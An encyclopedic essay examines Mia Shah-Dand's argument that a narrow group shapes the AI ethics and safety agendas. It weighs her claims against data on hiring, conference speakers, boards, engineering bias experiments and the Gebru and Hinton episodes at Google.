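# Mia Shah-Dand on whose voices shape AI ethics and AI safety

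## Mia Shah-Dand and her argument

Mia Shah-Dand, who also writes as Mia Dand, is a technology consultant in the United States and the founder of Women in AI Ethics (WAIE). Since 2018, this non-profit initiative has sought recognition for women and non-binary people who work on the harms of artificial intelligence. Shah-Dand argues that a narrow group of people decides which problems with AI count as important, and that the group stays narrow because companies, conferences, the press and investors keep choosing from it.

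### Career and organisations

Shah-Dand is chief executive of Lighthouse3, a research and advisory firm that helps large organisations adopt new technologies. Carnegie Council's *Mia Shah-Dand* places the firm in Oakland, California, and lists her as a former member of the advisory board for the council's Artificial Intelligence & Equality Initiative. She has run technology projects at Google, HP and eBay. In Nordic Engineers' *Introducing Mia Dand, founder of Women in AI Ethics*, a September 2022 interview, she traced her advocacy to the barriers she faced in the industry as a woman of colour, an immigrant, and the first in her family to earn a master's degree.

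WAIE grew out of a blog post, Lighthouse3's *12 Amazing Women in AI and Ethics to Follow in 2018* (2018), which Shah-Dand published in February 2018. Readers told her whom she had missed, and people in the field nominated their peers. She then published a longer list, "100 Brilliant Women in AI Ethics", which Lighthouse3 dates to 29 October 2018. The list became annual, and an organisation formed around it. According to Women in AI Ethics' *5 Year Impact Report* (2024), members first gathered in 2019, at Oxford and in Silicon Valley. In 2020 WAIE opened an online directory for recruiters and event organisers and ran a mentoring pilot with over 130 participants from 23 countries.

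In 2023 WAIE began offering free online classes with the public libraries of Brooklyn and San Mateo. The classes cover how algorithms work, generative AI and tools for staying safe. Shah-Dand offers them as an alternative to coding camps, which she considers reductive. In her view, people should be able to protect themselves from AI, and find work in it, without first becoming programmers. She also teaches AI literacy herself at the Brooklyn Public Library, according to her speaker biography for DeepFest, an AI conference.

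Shah-Dand criticizes the industry but also works in it. Her firm sells advice on responsible AI and helps fund WAIE, so she has a commercial interest in companies taking the subject seriously. That is a reason to look for evidence from people who do not share the interest, though it has no bearing on whether her argument is right.

### AI ethics and AI safety

AI ethics is research and advocacy on harms to people and societies, such as bias, surveillance and exploitation, mostly from AI systems already in use. AI safety is research and policy work on preventing serious accidents, misuse and loss of control, often focused on more capable future systems. Much safety work concerns existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or permanently and drastically reduces humanity's prospects.

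The mathematician Olle Häggström (2024) says in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* that the two fields differ mostly in emphasis, though he defines AI safety more narrowly, around existential risk. He also wants people to stop calling ethics "near-term" and safety "long-term", because many leading experts now expect the decisive breakthroughs within years.

AI ethics and AI safety researchers study some of the same problems but mostly write papers within their own field. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), an analysis of 3,555 papers, found several shared problems, although ethics papers concentrated on injustice and tangible harm while safety papers concentrated on anticipating what more capable systems might do. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) covers 6,442 papers from twelve machine learning and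 language processing conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found that over 80% of collaborations stayed within one field. If researchers from two equally large fields teamed up at random, about half of their collaborations would stay within one field, and the share would be higher if the fields were unequal in size. Some of the 80% may come from one field being bigger, but the same analysis also found that researchers from the two fields were farther apart in the wider co-authorship network.

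Many neighbouring specialities rarely write papers together and still get along, but AI ethics and AI safety quarrel over attention. Critics on the ethics side complain that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that people suffer now. Häggström, who is open about his sympathy for the safety side, expected to find safety researchers making the same kind of complaint about ethics, but mostly did not. He found that calls for the other camp to step back come overwhelmingly from ethics. The imbalance also has an innocent explanation, since whichever side is getting more attention has little reason to ask the other to step back.

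### The argument, step by step

Shah-Dand gave the shortest version of her thesis before the 2025 DeepFest conference, in an interview that appeared in DeepDive's *AI Ethics*. She said that technologies "reflect the values and priorities of those funding and building them." When she introduced the 2018 list, she quoted the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini, whose phrase "the coded gaze" refers to the way designers' priorities and prejudices shape AI systems. In 2022 Shah-Dand told Nordic Engineers that technologies reflect the priorities and biases of the people who build them, and by 2025 she had added the people who fund them.

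The one-line version of her argument rests on a causal account that she has not laid out in a single place. The order below is a reconstruction from several of her texts.

1. Companies hire some people, conferences invite them, the press credits them and investors back them, while others with relevant knowledge go without. Event organisers and hiring managers, she writes in the Women in AI Ethics report, excuse themselves by saying that they know no qualified women.
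2. The people who get in define the problems. Tech companies and the researchers they fund control the popular narratives about AI, she told Nordic Engineers.
3. Products and policy follow from those definitions. Her usual example of a product is facial recognition: Buolamwini found that commercial systems were less accurate for dark-skinned women. On policy she offers less, mainly the remark that politicians lack objective material on what AI can do for people and to them.
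4. People outside the group bear the errors, and those in charge do not listen to them. In Women in AI Ethics' *Changing the things we cannot accept*, from May 2023, she wrote that the industry routinely ignores expert warnings when the experts are women.
5. The outcome confirms the common picture of an expert. In 2022 she typed "computer scientist", "data scientist" and "expert" into DALL·E mini, a simple image generator, and each time got fuzzy pictures of white men. Anyone who carries that picture into the next round of hiring starts the sequence again.

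The fifth step turns the sequence into a loop, which makes her argument more than a complaint about fairness. If the loop runs as she describes, the small number of recognised women partly results from earlier choices, and the industry cannot cite that number as proof that few are qualified. She made the same point satirically in Women in AI Ethics' *I am giving up*, a 2024 April Fools' post in which she pretended to hand WAIE over to a "well-rested cis white man". Her ideal successor has a profile in the *New York Times* and ties to a prestigious institution or a big technology company, but does not need experience of the problems themselves.

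The third step most needs evidence, and Shah-Dand has stated it much more strongly at some times than at others. In 2022 she told Nordic Engineers that every AI failure "can be traced back to a lack of diversity" in the teams that design and develop the systems. That is too strong, because a system can also fail when its makers set it the wrong target, test it too little, or sell it for a use it can't handle, and a diverse team can do any of these things. In the same interview she named a competing cause herself, saying that technology built purely to maximise revenue will invariably harm people. If the pursuit of revenue causes the harm, a more diverse team under the same pressure may well ship the same product. Her 2025 wording accounts for this better because it includes the funders' priorities alongside the builders'.

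Shah-Dand uses her facial recognition example to argue that uniform teams produce biased systems. The example also fits a more modest claim, that people affected by an error are more likely to look for it, and Buolamwini's finding supports this second claim. Shah-Dand told DeepDive that women are at the forefront of AI ethics because many of the scholars who examined these systems found that nobody had designed them with women in mind. The more modest claim would be enough for most of her purposes. If people notice different problems depending on who they are, then whom organizations hire or invite affects which problems are found, even if it doesn't change the code.

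The argument also depends on Shah-Dand's view of expertise, which is that the engineers whom companies now favour are not the best judges of AI's problems. If they were, the loop would still be unfair to others but would do little damage to the agenda. She wants new criteria for technical competence, and she objects to "parachuting" technologists into hospitals and schools where nurses and teachers know the setting better. Her view is persuasive for hospitals, since much of what can go wrong with a diagnostic tool depends on how a ward works. It is less obviously right for questions about the inner workings of a model, which are the subject of a good deal of safety research, and her examples do not come from that area.

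Shah-Dand does not oppose AI. In the DeepDive interview, one of her reasons for investing in women was that it would spur innovation and create economic opportunities, an argument a consultant can make to clients.

### Her view of AI safety

Shah-Dand's early writing raised safety concerns alongside ethical ones, which does not fit the assumption that she has always been against AI safety. She opened the 2018 list, on Lighthouse3's site, by citing both biased algorithms and autonomous "killer" robots as reasons for immediate action. She wrote that decisions made now would settle the fate of future generations, and she closed by hoping for "safe, beneficial AI" that would not hurt the future of humanity. She also counted whether robots should have rights as part of the field. Her list of twelve, eight months earlier, had begun with the possibility of sentient machines.

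The list also included people from AI safety. One was Rosie Campbell, then assistant director of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a safety research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. CHAI (2018) reported that she was on the list and that Shah-Dand had invited her to a fireside chat about AI ethics. Another was Victoria Krakovna, who researches AI safety at DeepMind. In 2018 Shah-Dand evidently saw no reason to exclude safety researchers, though including them doesn't mean she shared their priorities, and peers' nominations had influenced the selection.

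Two of the six subject areas in WAIE's directory have "safety" in the name. "Commercial + systems safety" is about guardrails for autonomous systems and artificial agents, and "digital + physical safety" covers deepfakes, bots and autonomous weapons. These areas overlap with what safety researchers call accidents and misuse, but neither description mentions extinction or humans losing control of AI.

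The emphasis has changed since 2018. In its call for nominations to the 2025 list, Women in AI Ethics kept the 2018 warning about "the perils of unchecked AI" but replaced the reference to killer robots with "risk to human lives from flawed AI systems". The 2018 criteria asked for work on ethics as it relates to "robots and other artificial beings/systems". The 2025 criteria refer instead to the six subject areas and give priority to people from groups that are underrepresented in the industry.

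Her tone hardened in 2023. In her May essay about Geoffrey Hinton, a deep learning pioneer who had just left Google and was speaking about AI's dangers, she placed him among "tech bros" with a sudden change of heart. In April 2024 she wrote that a media frenzy, stirred up by "the peddlers of AI hype", often overshadows what women in the field have contributed and sacrificed; RAI Toolkit's *The AI Ethics Revolution* reproduces the passage. When DeepDive asked her in 2025 for three women everyone should listen to, she chose Timnit Gebru, Safiya Noble and Alex Hanna, all from the ethics side.

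In these passages she objects to who gets the credit and airtime, which is a separate question from whether the dangers are real. Meredith Whittaker, who was on the 2018 list and is now in WAIE's hall of fame, went further and dismissed existential risk as a "ghost story", in a remark that Häggström quotes. Shah-Dand's thesis doesn't support that conclusion. It might explain why a worry spreads quickly once famous men voice it, but it doesn't show how large the risk is. The harms she thinks have had too little attention also need evidence of their own, whoever pointed them out first.

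### How recent the record is

Shah-Dand published most of her work on the subject between 2018 and 2024. The two lists appeared in 2018, followed by a post on Google's dismissal of Gebru in December 2020, the essay with the image generator in August 2022, and the essay on Hinton on 5 May 2023. "The key issue at the heart of responsible AI — which humans matter?" followed in September 2023, according to the blog index of Women in AI Ethics, and a timeline of the field in April 2024. The five-year report appeared in May 2024 and the DeepFest interview in early 2025.

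WAIE planned to announce its 2025 list on 30 January of that year, with Shah-Dand still on the selection committee. In January 2026 the newest post on the Women in AI Ethics blog was from 10 July 2024, and in March 2026 the site's menu of annual lists still ended at 2025. The menu also had undated entries for a book festival and reading circles, so the organisation may be doing more than it reports on its blog. No statement by Shah-Dand from 2026 has been found.

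## Who is hired and invited to speak

Shah-Dand started making lists of women to rebut the excuse from organisers and hiring managers that they knew no "qualified" women. In Northeastern University's *She was named one of the 100 most brilliant women in AI* (2021), she pointed out that a directory of such women now existed, and said that "if you have only men on your staff, it's intentional."

She is more charitable in her five-year report for Women in AI Ethics (WAIE). People often write to WAIE for speaker recommendations, and many want to be introduced to the same few famous people. She writes that some are "genuinely unaware" of anyone else, while others are dazzled by celebrity. An organiser who doesn't know whom to ask can use a directory, but one who needs a famous name to sell tickets will probably ignore it.

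She also blames the common idea of an AI expert as an engineer or computer scientist, both jobs that men dominate. Organisers who start from that idea don't consider lawyers, nurses or sociologists. In her 2022 test, an image generator drew "expert" as a white man. The result illustrates the stereotype but is weak evidence about organisers, because such a model reproduces associations from the images and captions in its training data. Organisers may well have absorbed the same associations, but the test can't show that these guide their invitations.

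Her best-documented complaint about a panel concerns a session on women in AI ethics that CogX, a technology conference held online that year, advertised in June 2020 with only white women as speakers. In *AI Conference CogX Faces Scrutiny Over Diversity, Response Missteps*, an article for the news site Grit Daily, Rogers reported Shah-Dand's objection that the organisers had appropriated her work to promote the session. She said she respected everyone on the panel, but could not accept a discussion of ethics that left out Black women and other women of colour. Maria Axente, a member of the CogX editorial committee, defended the conference's record and agreed that Shah-Dand should have been on the panel. Rogers found a healthy mix of genders and ethnic backgrounds across the full programme, so a conference can be diverse overall and still put together an all-white panel.

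She advised organisers to fill speaking slots with women of colour first and, if none would come, to cancel the event and find out why. CogX cancelled the session but did not give the slot to an expert who had been overlooked. Rogers criticised the organisers for not telling attendees what they had removed or why.

Some evidence from mathematics suggests that the gender of a session's organisers affects who is invited to speak. *Addressing the underrepresentation of women in mathematics conferences* (2015) looked at sessions of the Joint Mathematics Meetings, a large American conference. Women averaged 38.3% of the speakers in sessions with at least one female organiser, compared with 19.8% in sessions organised only by men. Part of that gap may reflect differences between branches of mathematics, since a branch with more women will have more women both organising and speaking.

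### The pipeline dispute

Shah-Dand argues that the industry's and the media's fixation on the pipeline "deflects attention" from women who already work in the field and get passed over, which she calls erasure. The pipeline is the usual explanation for the shortage of women, and holds that too few study technical subjects, so too few are available to hire. HKS Student Policy Review's *Women and AI* similarly argues that women's representation in AI development starts with educational opportunities. Shah-Dand doesn't deny the shortfall, and puts women at about a third of the science and technology workforce.

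The figures support part of each position. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 220,520 leading AI authors and inventors in the United States in 2025, of whom 27.65% are women. That is roughly 61,000 people, so an American organiser who knows no qualified women hasn't looked very hard. But the report also finds women underrepresented at every level of AI-related degrees, which is what the pipeline explanation predicts. In almost every country it covers, the ratio of men to women among authors and inventors has stayed flat since 2010. (China is not in the data.)

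Education does less to explain what happens to women after they qualify. *Analyzing the Machine Learning Conference Review Process* (2020) studied submissions to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, and found a smaller share of women there than in computer science as a whole, where they were 23.2% of American PhD students in 2019. Reviewers accepted 23.5% of papers with a woman as first author and 27.1% of those with a man. Women's papers also scored slightly lower on average, though the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.085).

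The ICLR figures don't show whether the papers were equally good. *Decoding Gender Bias* (Craig and Van Effenterre, 2024) uses data from 60,000 mock job interviews on a platform that also measured coding performance automatically. Interviewers rated women's code quality and problem solving 12% of a standard deviation lower than men's. If the ratings follow a bell curve, that puts the average woman at about the 45th percentile of the men. Half of the gap remained after controlling for the automated measures. The effect is small, and some of what remains may reflect skills that the software misses. Still, the people in these interviews had already come through the pipeline, and a small penalty can add up over a career with many evaluations.

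Hiring figures for 2025 show women further behind in the most senior AI jobs. LinkedIn found from its members' profiles that women made up 26% of new hires for AI roles in the United States, compared with half of hires for other jobs, according to Axios' *Women are missing out on the AI jobs boom* (2026). CIO Dive adds that women were 20% of hires for head of AI and 18% for technical staff positions. Across the 27 countries in the study, they held 13% of top executive AI posts at AI companies. Other publications give higher numbers because they count different people. WomenTech Network lists women as 34.3% of American AI professionals on LinkedIn in 2025, but that figure includes everyone in the field, not only new hires.

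Company boards look much like the executive ranks. Hinchliffe (2025), in *More than 40% of AI startups in California*, reported on a study of 140 of the best-funded private AI companies headquartered in California. Women held 15% of board seats, and more than 40% of the boards had no women. Women made up 9% of directors at companies with $50 million to $99 million in funding, and 19% at those with over $100 million. Hinchliffe suggests that the larger companies start looking for commercial and operational experience, and find women who have it. She also explains that founders and investors hold most of the seats, and that boards tend to fill vacancies from their own networks, which is close to Shah-Dand's account of conferences.

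The flat trend since 2010 weakens the argument that time will fix the problem, at least for people who entered the field in the past fifteen years. The argument is that today's executives and directors started out when there were fewer women in AI. The AI ethics researcher Sasha Luccioni blamed the culture. After OpenAI removed the only two women on its board in 2023, she told WIRED that AI was "not a very welcoming field for women", as quoted by Futurism.

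### Conference speakers and the role of chance

The case against conferences is weaker than the case against boards, because women's share of speakers at many large events is about the same as their share of the field. Get News' *The tech conference gender gap* (2025), a press release about a count by the company Pomona Partners, reports that women were 32.6% of speakers at 12 major technology conferences in 2024. At London Tech Week, the share was 49.3%. HKS Student Policy Review reported that women were 30% of speakers and 37% of attendees at Web Summit Qatar the same year. These are general technology events, and sessions on AI could look different.

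A count of AI events in Asia gave much worse results. Zhu, in *Why missing women's voices at AI conferences should spark concern*, checked the line-ups of 21 conferences late in 2023. Women made up less than 30% of the speakers at 20 of them, and less than 15% at more than half. One summit in Tokyo listed 69 men and 13 women. Zhu found the events through Google and judged gender from names and photographs, so the numbers are rough, but the gap is too wide for errors in the method to explain.

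Chance alone will produce some all-male panels and teams, especially small ones. If organisers drew four speakers at random from a field that was 30% women, they would get four men about 24% of the time (0.7⁴). A team of five drawn from a pool that was 26% women, LinkedIn's figure, would be all men about 22% of the time. For a staff of twenty, the chance falls to about one in 400. Shah-Dand's word "intentional" is therefore unfair to a small start-up and much more reasonable for a company with dozens of employees, though a biased process can also produce an all-male staff without anyone intending it. Chance is also an implausible explanation for twenty all-male panels at one conference.

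### Referrals in AI safety

People who want to work at AI safety organisations have made similar criticisms of them. *The Cost of a Closed Loop*, a pseudonymous essay from 2026, describes a product designer's year of trying to enter the part of the field that overlaps with animal welfare. One organisation rejected the designer three times in nine months, showed the designer's product in its fundraising material, and then asked for volunteer help with graphics. The designer concludes that programmes choose people through referrals and that the same names turn up "first as fellows, then facilitators, then founders." Another organisation that turned the designer down for a job listed 31 technical employees, two of them women.

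This is one person's account of a few applications, and the essay doesn't name the organisations, which have had no chance to reply. The count of women among the 31 team members is harder to dismiss. Random hiring from a pool with 26% women would produce two or fewer among 31 less than 1% of the time. If the pool has 18% women, LinkedIn's figure for technical staff, the chance rises to about 6%, which is unusual but not strong evidence of bias. The team may also be unrepresentative, because the designer looked at its page after a rejection and people are more likely to write about a page that shocks them.

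The essay's main argument is arithmetical and incomplete. Effective altruism, the movement behind many of these programmes, is about 70% male, and the designer cites a figure that three in four people refer candidates of their own gender. If that rate held for men and women alike, 60% of the people referred would be men (0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25), and hiring from those referrals would slowly make the movement more balanced. For referrals to stay 70% male, men would have to refer their own gender more often than women do, for example 82% of the time against 58%. That is quite plausible where everyone knows mostly men, but the essay has no data to support it.

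### The list and the directory

Women in AI Ethics took nominations for its 2025 list until 24 December 2024, and a committee of eight had most of January to review them. Committee members cannot appear on the list they select. The committee doesn't rank the names, and it looks for "hidden figures" over influencers. It picks 100 new people each year so that the list doesn't keep promoting the same few. A separate hall of fame honours the established names.

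Nominees must work mainly on ethical or responsible AI, and must also actively promote both responsible AI and diversity. The second condition makes the list less useful as a reply to the excuse about qualified women, because it excludes some experts an organiser might want, such as a first-rate researcher on algorithmic bias who takes no part in diversity work.

The list deliberately includes non-technical disciplines. The 2024 edition had lawyers, human rights activists and anthropologists, and Shah-Dand writes that their knowledge is critical for seeing the technology's full impact. She complains that the industry ranks the humanities and social sciences, where there are more women, below engineering. WAIE has also begun to map career paths into AI for people from fields such as law and human resources. This wider definition of expertise immediately makes more women visible, but it does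 less for women engineers whose interviewers mark them down.

The directory makes it easier to search for people to hire or invite. It is free to use and had over 900 entries by 2023. At least one independent source, Zhu, suggested it to conference organisers as a starting point. It should help those who are "genuinely unaware", but it can't make an unknown speaker famous or change the views of a company that thinks only engineers are experts.

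Shah-Dand concedes in the Women in AI Ethics report that lists are prone to self-selection bias and go out of date as soon as they appear. She also says a list can't solve the diversity problem without active participation from "the folks in charge". She might have added that nominations are a kind of referral, so WAIE's own network can shape whom it finds. Chhavi Chauhan, for example, was on WAIE's 2022 list and on the committee that chose the 2025 list. The rule about new names and the priority for underrepresented groups work against this, though their effect is hard to judge from outside.

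On 15 January 2024 the advisory board of Women in AI Ethics (WAIE) published a statement complaining that the media had ignored its list for years and now took an interest only because of allegations about the personal conduct of one past honoree. The board argued that people often use the actions of a few women to justify excluding all of them. It said the lists reflect professional accomplishments and publicly stated values at the time, and promised to reconsider a choice if a nominee's words or deeds no longer matched the community's values. The complaint about a double standard may be fair, but WAIE presents its honorees as ethical voices as well as experts, which invites questions about their conduct that a plain directory would mostly avoid.

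No published evidence shows that the list or the directory changed who got hired or who appeared on panels. The Women in AI Ethics report counts more than 3,000 event participants, 28,000 article views and 7,000 Twitter followers, but not speaking invitations or job offers that came through the directory. Shah-Dand writes that the list has "helped disperse some of the attention" to lesser-known people, which is plausible, but she gives no figures. Tina Eliassi-Rad, a computer scientist on the 2021 list, described another kind of benefit. She told Northeastern University that the list shows how many qualified women there are, and called it "sort of like a sisterhood".

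The flat national figures don't show that the list failed, either, because a hundred names a year could hardly change a ratio among 220,000 people. A fairer test would compare the change in honorees' invitations after their selection with the change over the same period for nominees who narrowly missed out. WAIE presumably has the nomination records to do this.

### Do uniform teams build biased systems?

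The most direct test of Shah-Dand's claim that uniform teams produce biased systems mostly goes against it. In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) asked about 400 machine learning engineers to each build an algorithm that predicts a person's mathematical ability from biographical details on a job application. Most of the engineers were students in a university bootcamp, and 60 were experienced freelancers. Each engineer applied their algorithm to 20,000 new people whose real test scores the researchers had, for a total of 8.2 million predictions.

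The researchers divided the engineers at random into four groups:

- A control group received training data with realistic sampling problems, so that the people in it did not represent the population.
- Another group received data without those problems.
- A group with the flawed data also got a short reminder that algorithms can be biased.
- The last group got the flawed data, the reminder, and a plain-language paper on how to correct for such samples.

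To measure bias, the researchers also had the algorithms score pairs of candidates who were identical except for gender.

Flawed data caused most of the bias. A third of the benefit of better data came from engineers working harder when they had it. The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by making them less erratic, but did little to reduce bias. Engineers who understood the technical paper did reduce bias, but most didn't follow its advice and ended up with worse algorithms than the group that got only the reminder.

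Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that engineers wrote less biased code if they were women, belonged to a minority, or showed less implicit bias about gender and careers on a psychological test. The result is informative about women, who were 29% of the sample, or well over 100 people, but it is very weak evidence about Black and Latino engineers, who were only about 5%, or some 20 people spread over four groups.

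The engineers' errors did correlate within demographic groups, especially by gender. Two men tended to make similar mistakes, while a man and a woman made largely unrelated ones, so averaging the predictions of a mixed pair gave better results. If two predictors have errors of equal variance $\sigma^2$ and correlation $\rho$, the error of their average has variance $\sigma^2(1+\rho)/2$, which is half the original variance when the errors are unrelated ($\rho = 0$) and the same as the original when they are identical ($\rho = 1$). This is a good argument for mixed teams, but it concerns accuracy. If flawed data leads both engineers to underrate women by the same amount, their average will underrate women by that amount too.

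The experiment does not rule out the more modest claim that people are more likely to look for errors that affect them. The researchers chose the task, supplied the data and decided what to measure, whereas in a company, people at the company make those choices. If data is the main source of bias, it matters a great deal who collects and checks it.

Research on the people who judge a system's outputs gives this claim some support. *Whose Preferences?* (2024) trained classifiers on fairness judgments from different demographic groups and found statistically significant differences between the resulting models by gender, race and age. But a model did not reliably work best for the group whose judgments it was trained on.

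de Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhaes (2026), in *The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development*, asked developers directly. They interviewed 25 people from four AI projects at one software company operating in Brazil and Portugal, including a project on facial recognition. The interviewees credited diverse teams with spotting biases that others would have missed and with questioning assumptions about data. That is what Shah-Dand would expect, but the study relies on what staff said about their own teams and did not measure whether the finished systems were any fairer. The researchers chose projects whose staff were available and whose work the company was willing to discuss, which may have favoured teams that were happy with how they worked.

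## Who is credited for warning about AI harms

Geoffrey Hinton left Google at the start of May 2023 to talk freely about the dangers of AI, and his warning made the front page of the *New York Times*. Shah-Dand responded within days in "Changing the things we cannot accept", an essay on the Women in AI Ethics site. She compared his reception with the treatment of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who had co-led Google's Ethical AI team. In her account, Google fired both women for pointing out the risks of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Hinton did not risk similar treatment, she wrote, because he had left on good terms and planned to keep praising the company. She took the coverage as proof that the media give a platform to people who are already powerful, and as one reason why all-white, all-male panels persist.

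Shah-Dand was interested in Gebru's work before it made the news. Lighthouse3's *How are you doing?* describes a fireside chat the two held in 2020, while Gebru still worked at Google.

### "Stochastic Parrots" and the two departures

The dispute at Google began with "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper Gebru and Mitchell wrote in late 2020 with the linguist Emily Bender and several others. According to Simonite (2021), in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, the paper relied on earlier studies and contained no new experiments. The title compares a language model to a parrot, which can repeat offensive words without knowing what they imply.

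The paper warned about the energy that training consumes and about the training text, which engineers took from the web in such quantities that nobody could check it. OpenAI's GPT-3 was trained on almost half a trillion words. Web text also represents some people much better than others: fewer than 15% of Wikipedia's contributors were women, as Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023) notes, and 67% of Reddit's users were men. A model trained on such text can repeat and spread its prejudices. Filtering out offensive words only partly helps, because it also removes text in which marginalised groups have reclaimed those words.

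In November 2020 a Google vice president, Megan Kacholia, told Gebru to withdraw the paper or take the Google employees' names off it. Gebru offered to remove her own name if the company explained who had reviewed the paper and made its review process more transparent. Otherwise, she wrote, she would leave after preparing her team. She also accused Google of "silencing marginalized voices" in an email to an internal list for women. Kacholia refused the offer and ended Gebru's employment sooner than Gebru had proposed, citing the email to the list as behaviour unfit for a manager.

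Google maintains that Gebru resigned. Jeff Dean, its head of research, said that the paper fell below the company's standard, partly because it left out newer work on making language models more energy-efficient, and that the authors had not followed the approval process. Simonite reports that the paper had passed internal review and that a leading conference on fairness later accepted it. Gebru had raised the possibility of leaving, so Google's version has some basis, but "fired" is closer to what happened because the company chose the date and gave her no chance to reconsider.

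Mitchell's case is harder to judge from outside. After Gebru left, Mitchell used a script to search her own work email for evidence of discrimination, and Google suspended her, then fired her in February 2021. Kahn (2021), in *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group*, quotes the company's explanation that she had removed confidential documents and other employees' private data from its network. Her lawyers said Google fired her after she raised concerns about race and gender equity.

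Shah-Dand's phrase about pointing out the risks of language models therefore simplifies both cases. The paper set off the dispute with Gebru, but Gebru told MIT Technology Review that she didn't think the outcome was only about the paper. In Mitchell's case, neither side gave language models as the reason for her dismissal. If Mitchell's lawyers are right, her dismissal is stronger evidence for Shah-Dand's wider complaint about the industry's treatment of women than for the claim about ignored warnings.

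### Why some people noticed first

Shah-Dand told DeepDive that women are prominent in AI ethics because nobody had designed these systems with them in mind. Several scholars' own experiences illustrate this. As a student, Joy Buolamwini found that face-detection software often failed to detect her dark-skinned face, and years later she got a similar program to work by putting on a white Halloween mask. Safiya Noble typed "Black girls" into Google while looking for activities for her daughter and nieces, and got pages of racist pornography.

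Buolamwini followed up on her experience with the 2018 Gender Shades study, in which she and Gebru tested commercial services, including those of IBM and Microsoft, that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The services were wrong up to 34.7% of the time for darker-skinned women, compared with 0.8% for white men. The likely cause was training photographs from the web, which overrepresented men, white people and Westerners.

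A company can miss a gap like that if it looks only at average accuracy. Suppose a test set is 90% white men and 10% darker-skinned women. At the study's error rates, the software would get 4.2% of the faces wrong (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 34.7), and its makers could advertise it as 96% accurate. To find the gap, someone has to think of splitting the results by skin type and sex, and a woman whose face the software has just missed has an obvious reason to do so.

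IBM and Microsoft responded with contrite statements. At Google, the Ethical AI team helped persuade the company to limit its face recognition service to public figures and to vetted customers in the media. Microsoft and Amazon had sold theirs for years with few restrictions. Mitchell and Gebru also introduced "model cards", short public summaries of where a system works well and where it doesn't, which Google's cloud division adopted.

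Police use of face recognition continued to cause harm. Rolling Stone India describes how police wrongfully arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, in 2020 and Porcha Woodruff in 2023. They held Woodruff for 11 hours while she was eight months pregnant. Those cases involved matching a face to a particular person, which is a different task from guessing gender, so the 34.7% figure doesn't measure how often police software goes wrong.

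People can also find errors that don't affect them. Mitchell, who is white, noticed at Microsoft that a captioning system called pale people "person" and dark-skinned people "Black person". Inioluwa Deborah Raji found that an image filter she had helped build flagged people of colour too often, because they appeared more often in the pornography and other material in its training data. Men also worked on the subject early. Moritz Hardt co-founded a workshop on fairness in machine learning that first met in 2014, and recalls that people thought the subject was silly to study. Simonite adds that the workshop's speakers mostly treated fairness as a mathematical problem and said less about whom the systems harmed, which is the kind of difference one would expect from Shah-Dand's account.

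If people's positions affect which dangers they notice, the same is true of Hinton. He had spent his career on neural networks, the technology behind modern AI, and said he had recently changed his mind about how well they could reason.

### Did Hinton warn of the same thing?

The best reply to Shah-Dand's comparison is that Hinton and Gebru warned about different dangers, so crediting one doesn't deny credit to the other. O'Brien (2023), in *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings*, reported Hinton's fear that machines smarter than people would learn to manipulate them and threaten humanity's survival. The parrot paper started from nearly the opposite premise, that language models imitate text without understanding it. Gebru had already written on Facebook in 2016 that she was "not worried about machines taking over the world" and instead feared "groupthink, insularity, and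 arrogance" among AI researchers.

Some of Hinton's critics missed that his concerns differed from those of Gebru's team. Daily Dot quotes a social media user who said that his concerns were "the very same" ones for which Google had silenced her team. Shah-Dand doesn't call them the same, but in her essay she groups both as risks of AI and doesn't explain how they differ, except to dismiss his as imaginary.

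Hinton drew the distinction himself when CNN's Jake Tapper asked him in May 2023 about Gebru's dismissal, saying that her ideas "aren't as existentially serious" as the prospect of machines taking over. Whittaker, who had left Google after organising protests there, called the remark stunning in Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI's biggest risk isn't 'consciousness'*. She argued that present harms are existential for the people who suffer them, and that Hinton could overlook them because they didn't threaten him. Mitchell told O'Brien that Hinton was skipping over discrimination, hate speech and non-consensual pornography "to worry about something farther off."

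That August, Rolling Stone asked Hinton whether he stood by his view. He did, but added that bias and discrimination "are happening now and need to be confronted urgently." Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, quotes only the first half of his answer, as evidence that AI safety disregards such harms. The full sentence ranks the two dangers without dismissing either. One can disagree with the ranking, as Whittaker does, but she was also using "existential" to refer to the lives and livelihoods of particular people, while Hinton meant the survival of humanity.

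The reply doesn't explain the headlines as well, because Hinton wasn't the first to warn about a takeover either. Toronto Life's *Rage Against the Machine* points out that Elon Musk had done so for years, and that few AI experts took the idea seriously until Hinton, with his unmatched authority, took it up. Hinton evidently got the attention because of his standing, and also because he was criticising his own life's work, which the *New York Times* mentioned in its headline.

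Standing, unlike gender, explains why experts responded much more coolly to men who had given the same warning earlier. Shah-Dand could answer that standing itself results from who gets hired, funded and praised. That is true in general, but Hinton also earned much of his standing by pursuing neural networks when most of the field had given up on them.

Her comparison is most convincing about who took a risk. Hinton was 75 and retiring, whereas Gebru and Mitchell were in mid-career. Whittaker mainly complained that Hinton had not supported colleagues who spoke up when it was dangerous. Hinton told Rolling Stone that he had never dealt with Gebru at Google, and that he had kept quiet about her dismissal because colleagues he trusted disagreed about it.

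### Testing the claim of erasure

Shah-Dand's complaint of erasure extends to press coverage. The best-known example since her essay is a "who's who" of modern AI that the *New York Times* published in December 2023, which named only men. LeadDev noted this in April 2024 in a list of women the newspaper might have considered.

Whether chance could explain an all-male list depends on whom the newspaper was choosing from. A dozen people picked at random from America's leading AI authors and inventors, 27.65% of whom are women by Stanford HAI's count, would include no women about 2% of the time. Among top executives at AI companies, 13% of whom are women by LinkedIn's count, the chance rises to about 19%. Editors who choose from executives will therefore produce all-male lists fairly often without any further bias. But Mira Murati, who was on LeadDev's list, had led work on ChatGPT as OpenAI's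 chief technology officer and would have been a natural choice even for a list of executives.

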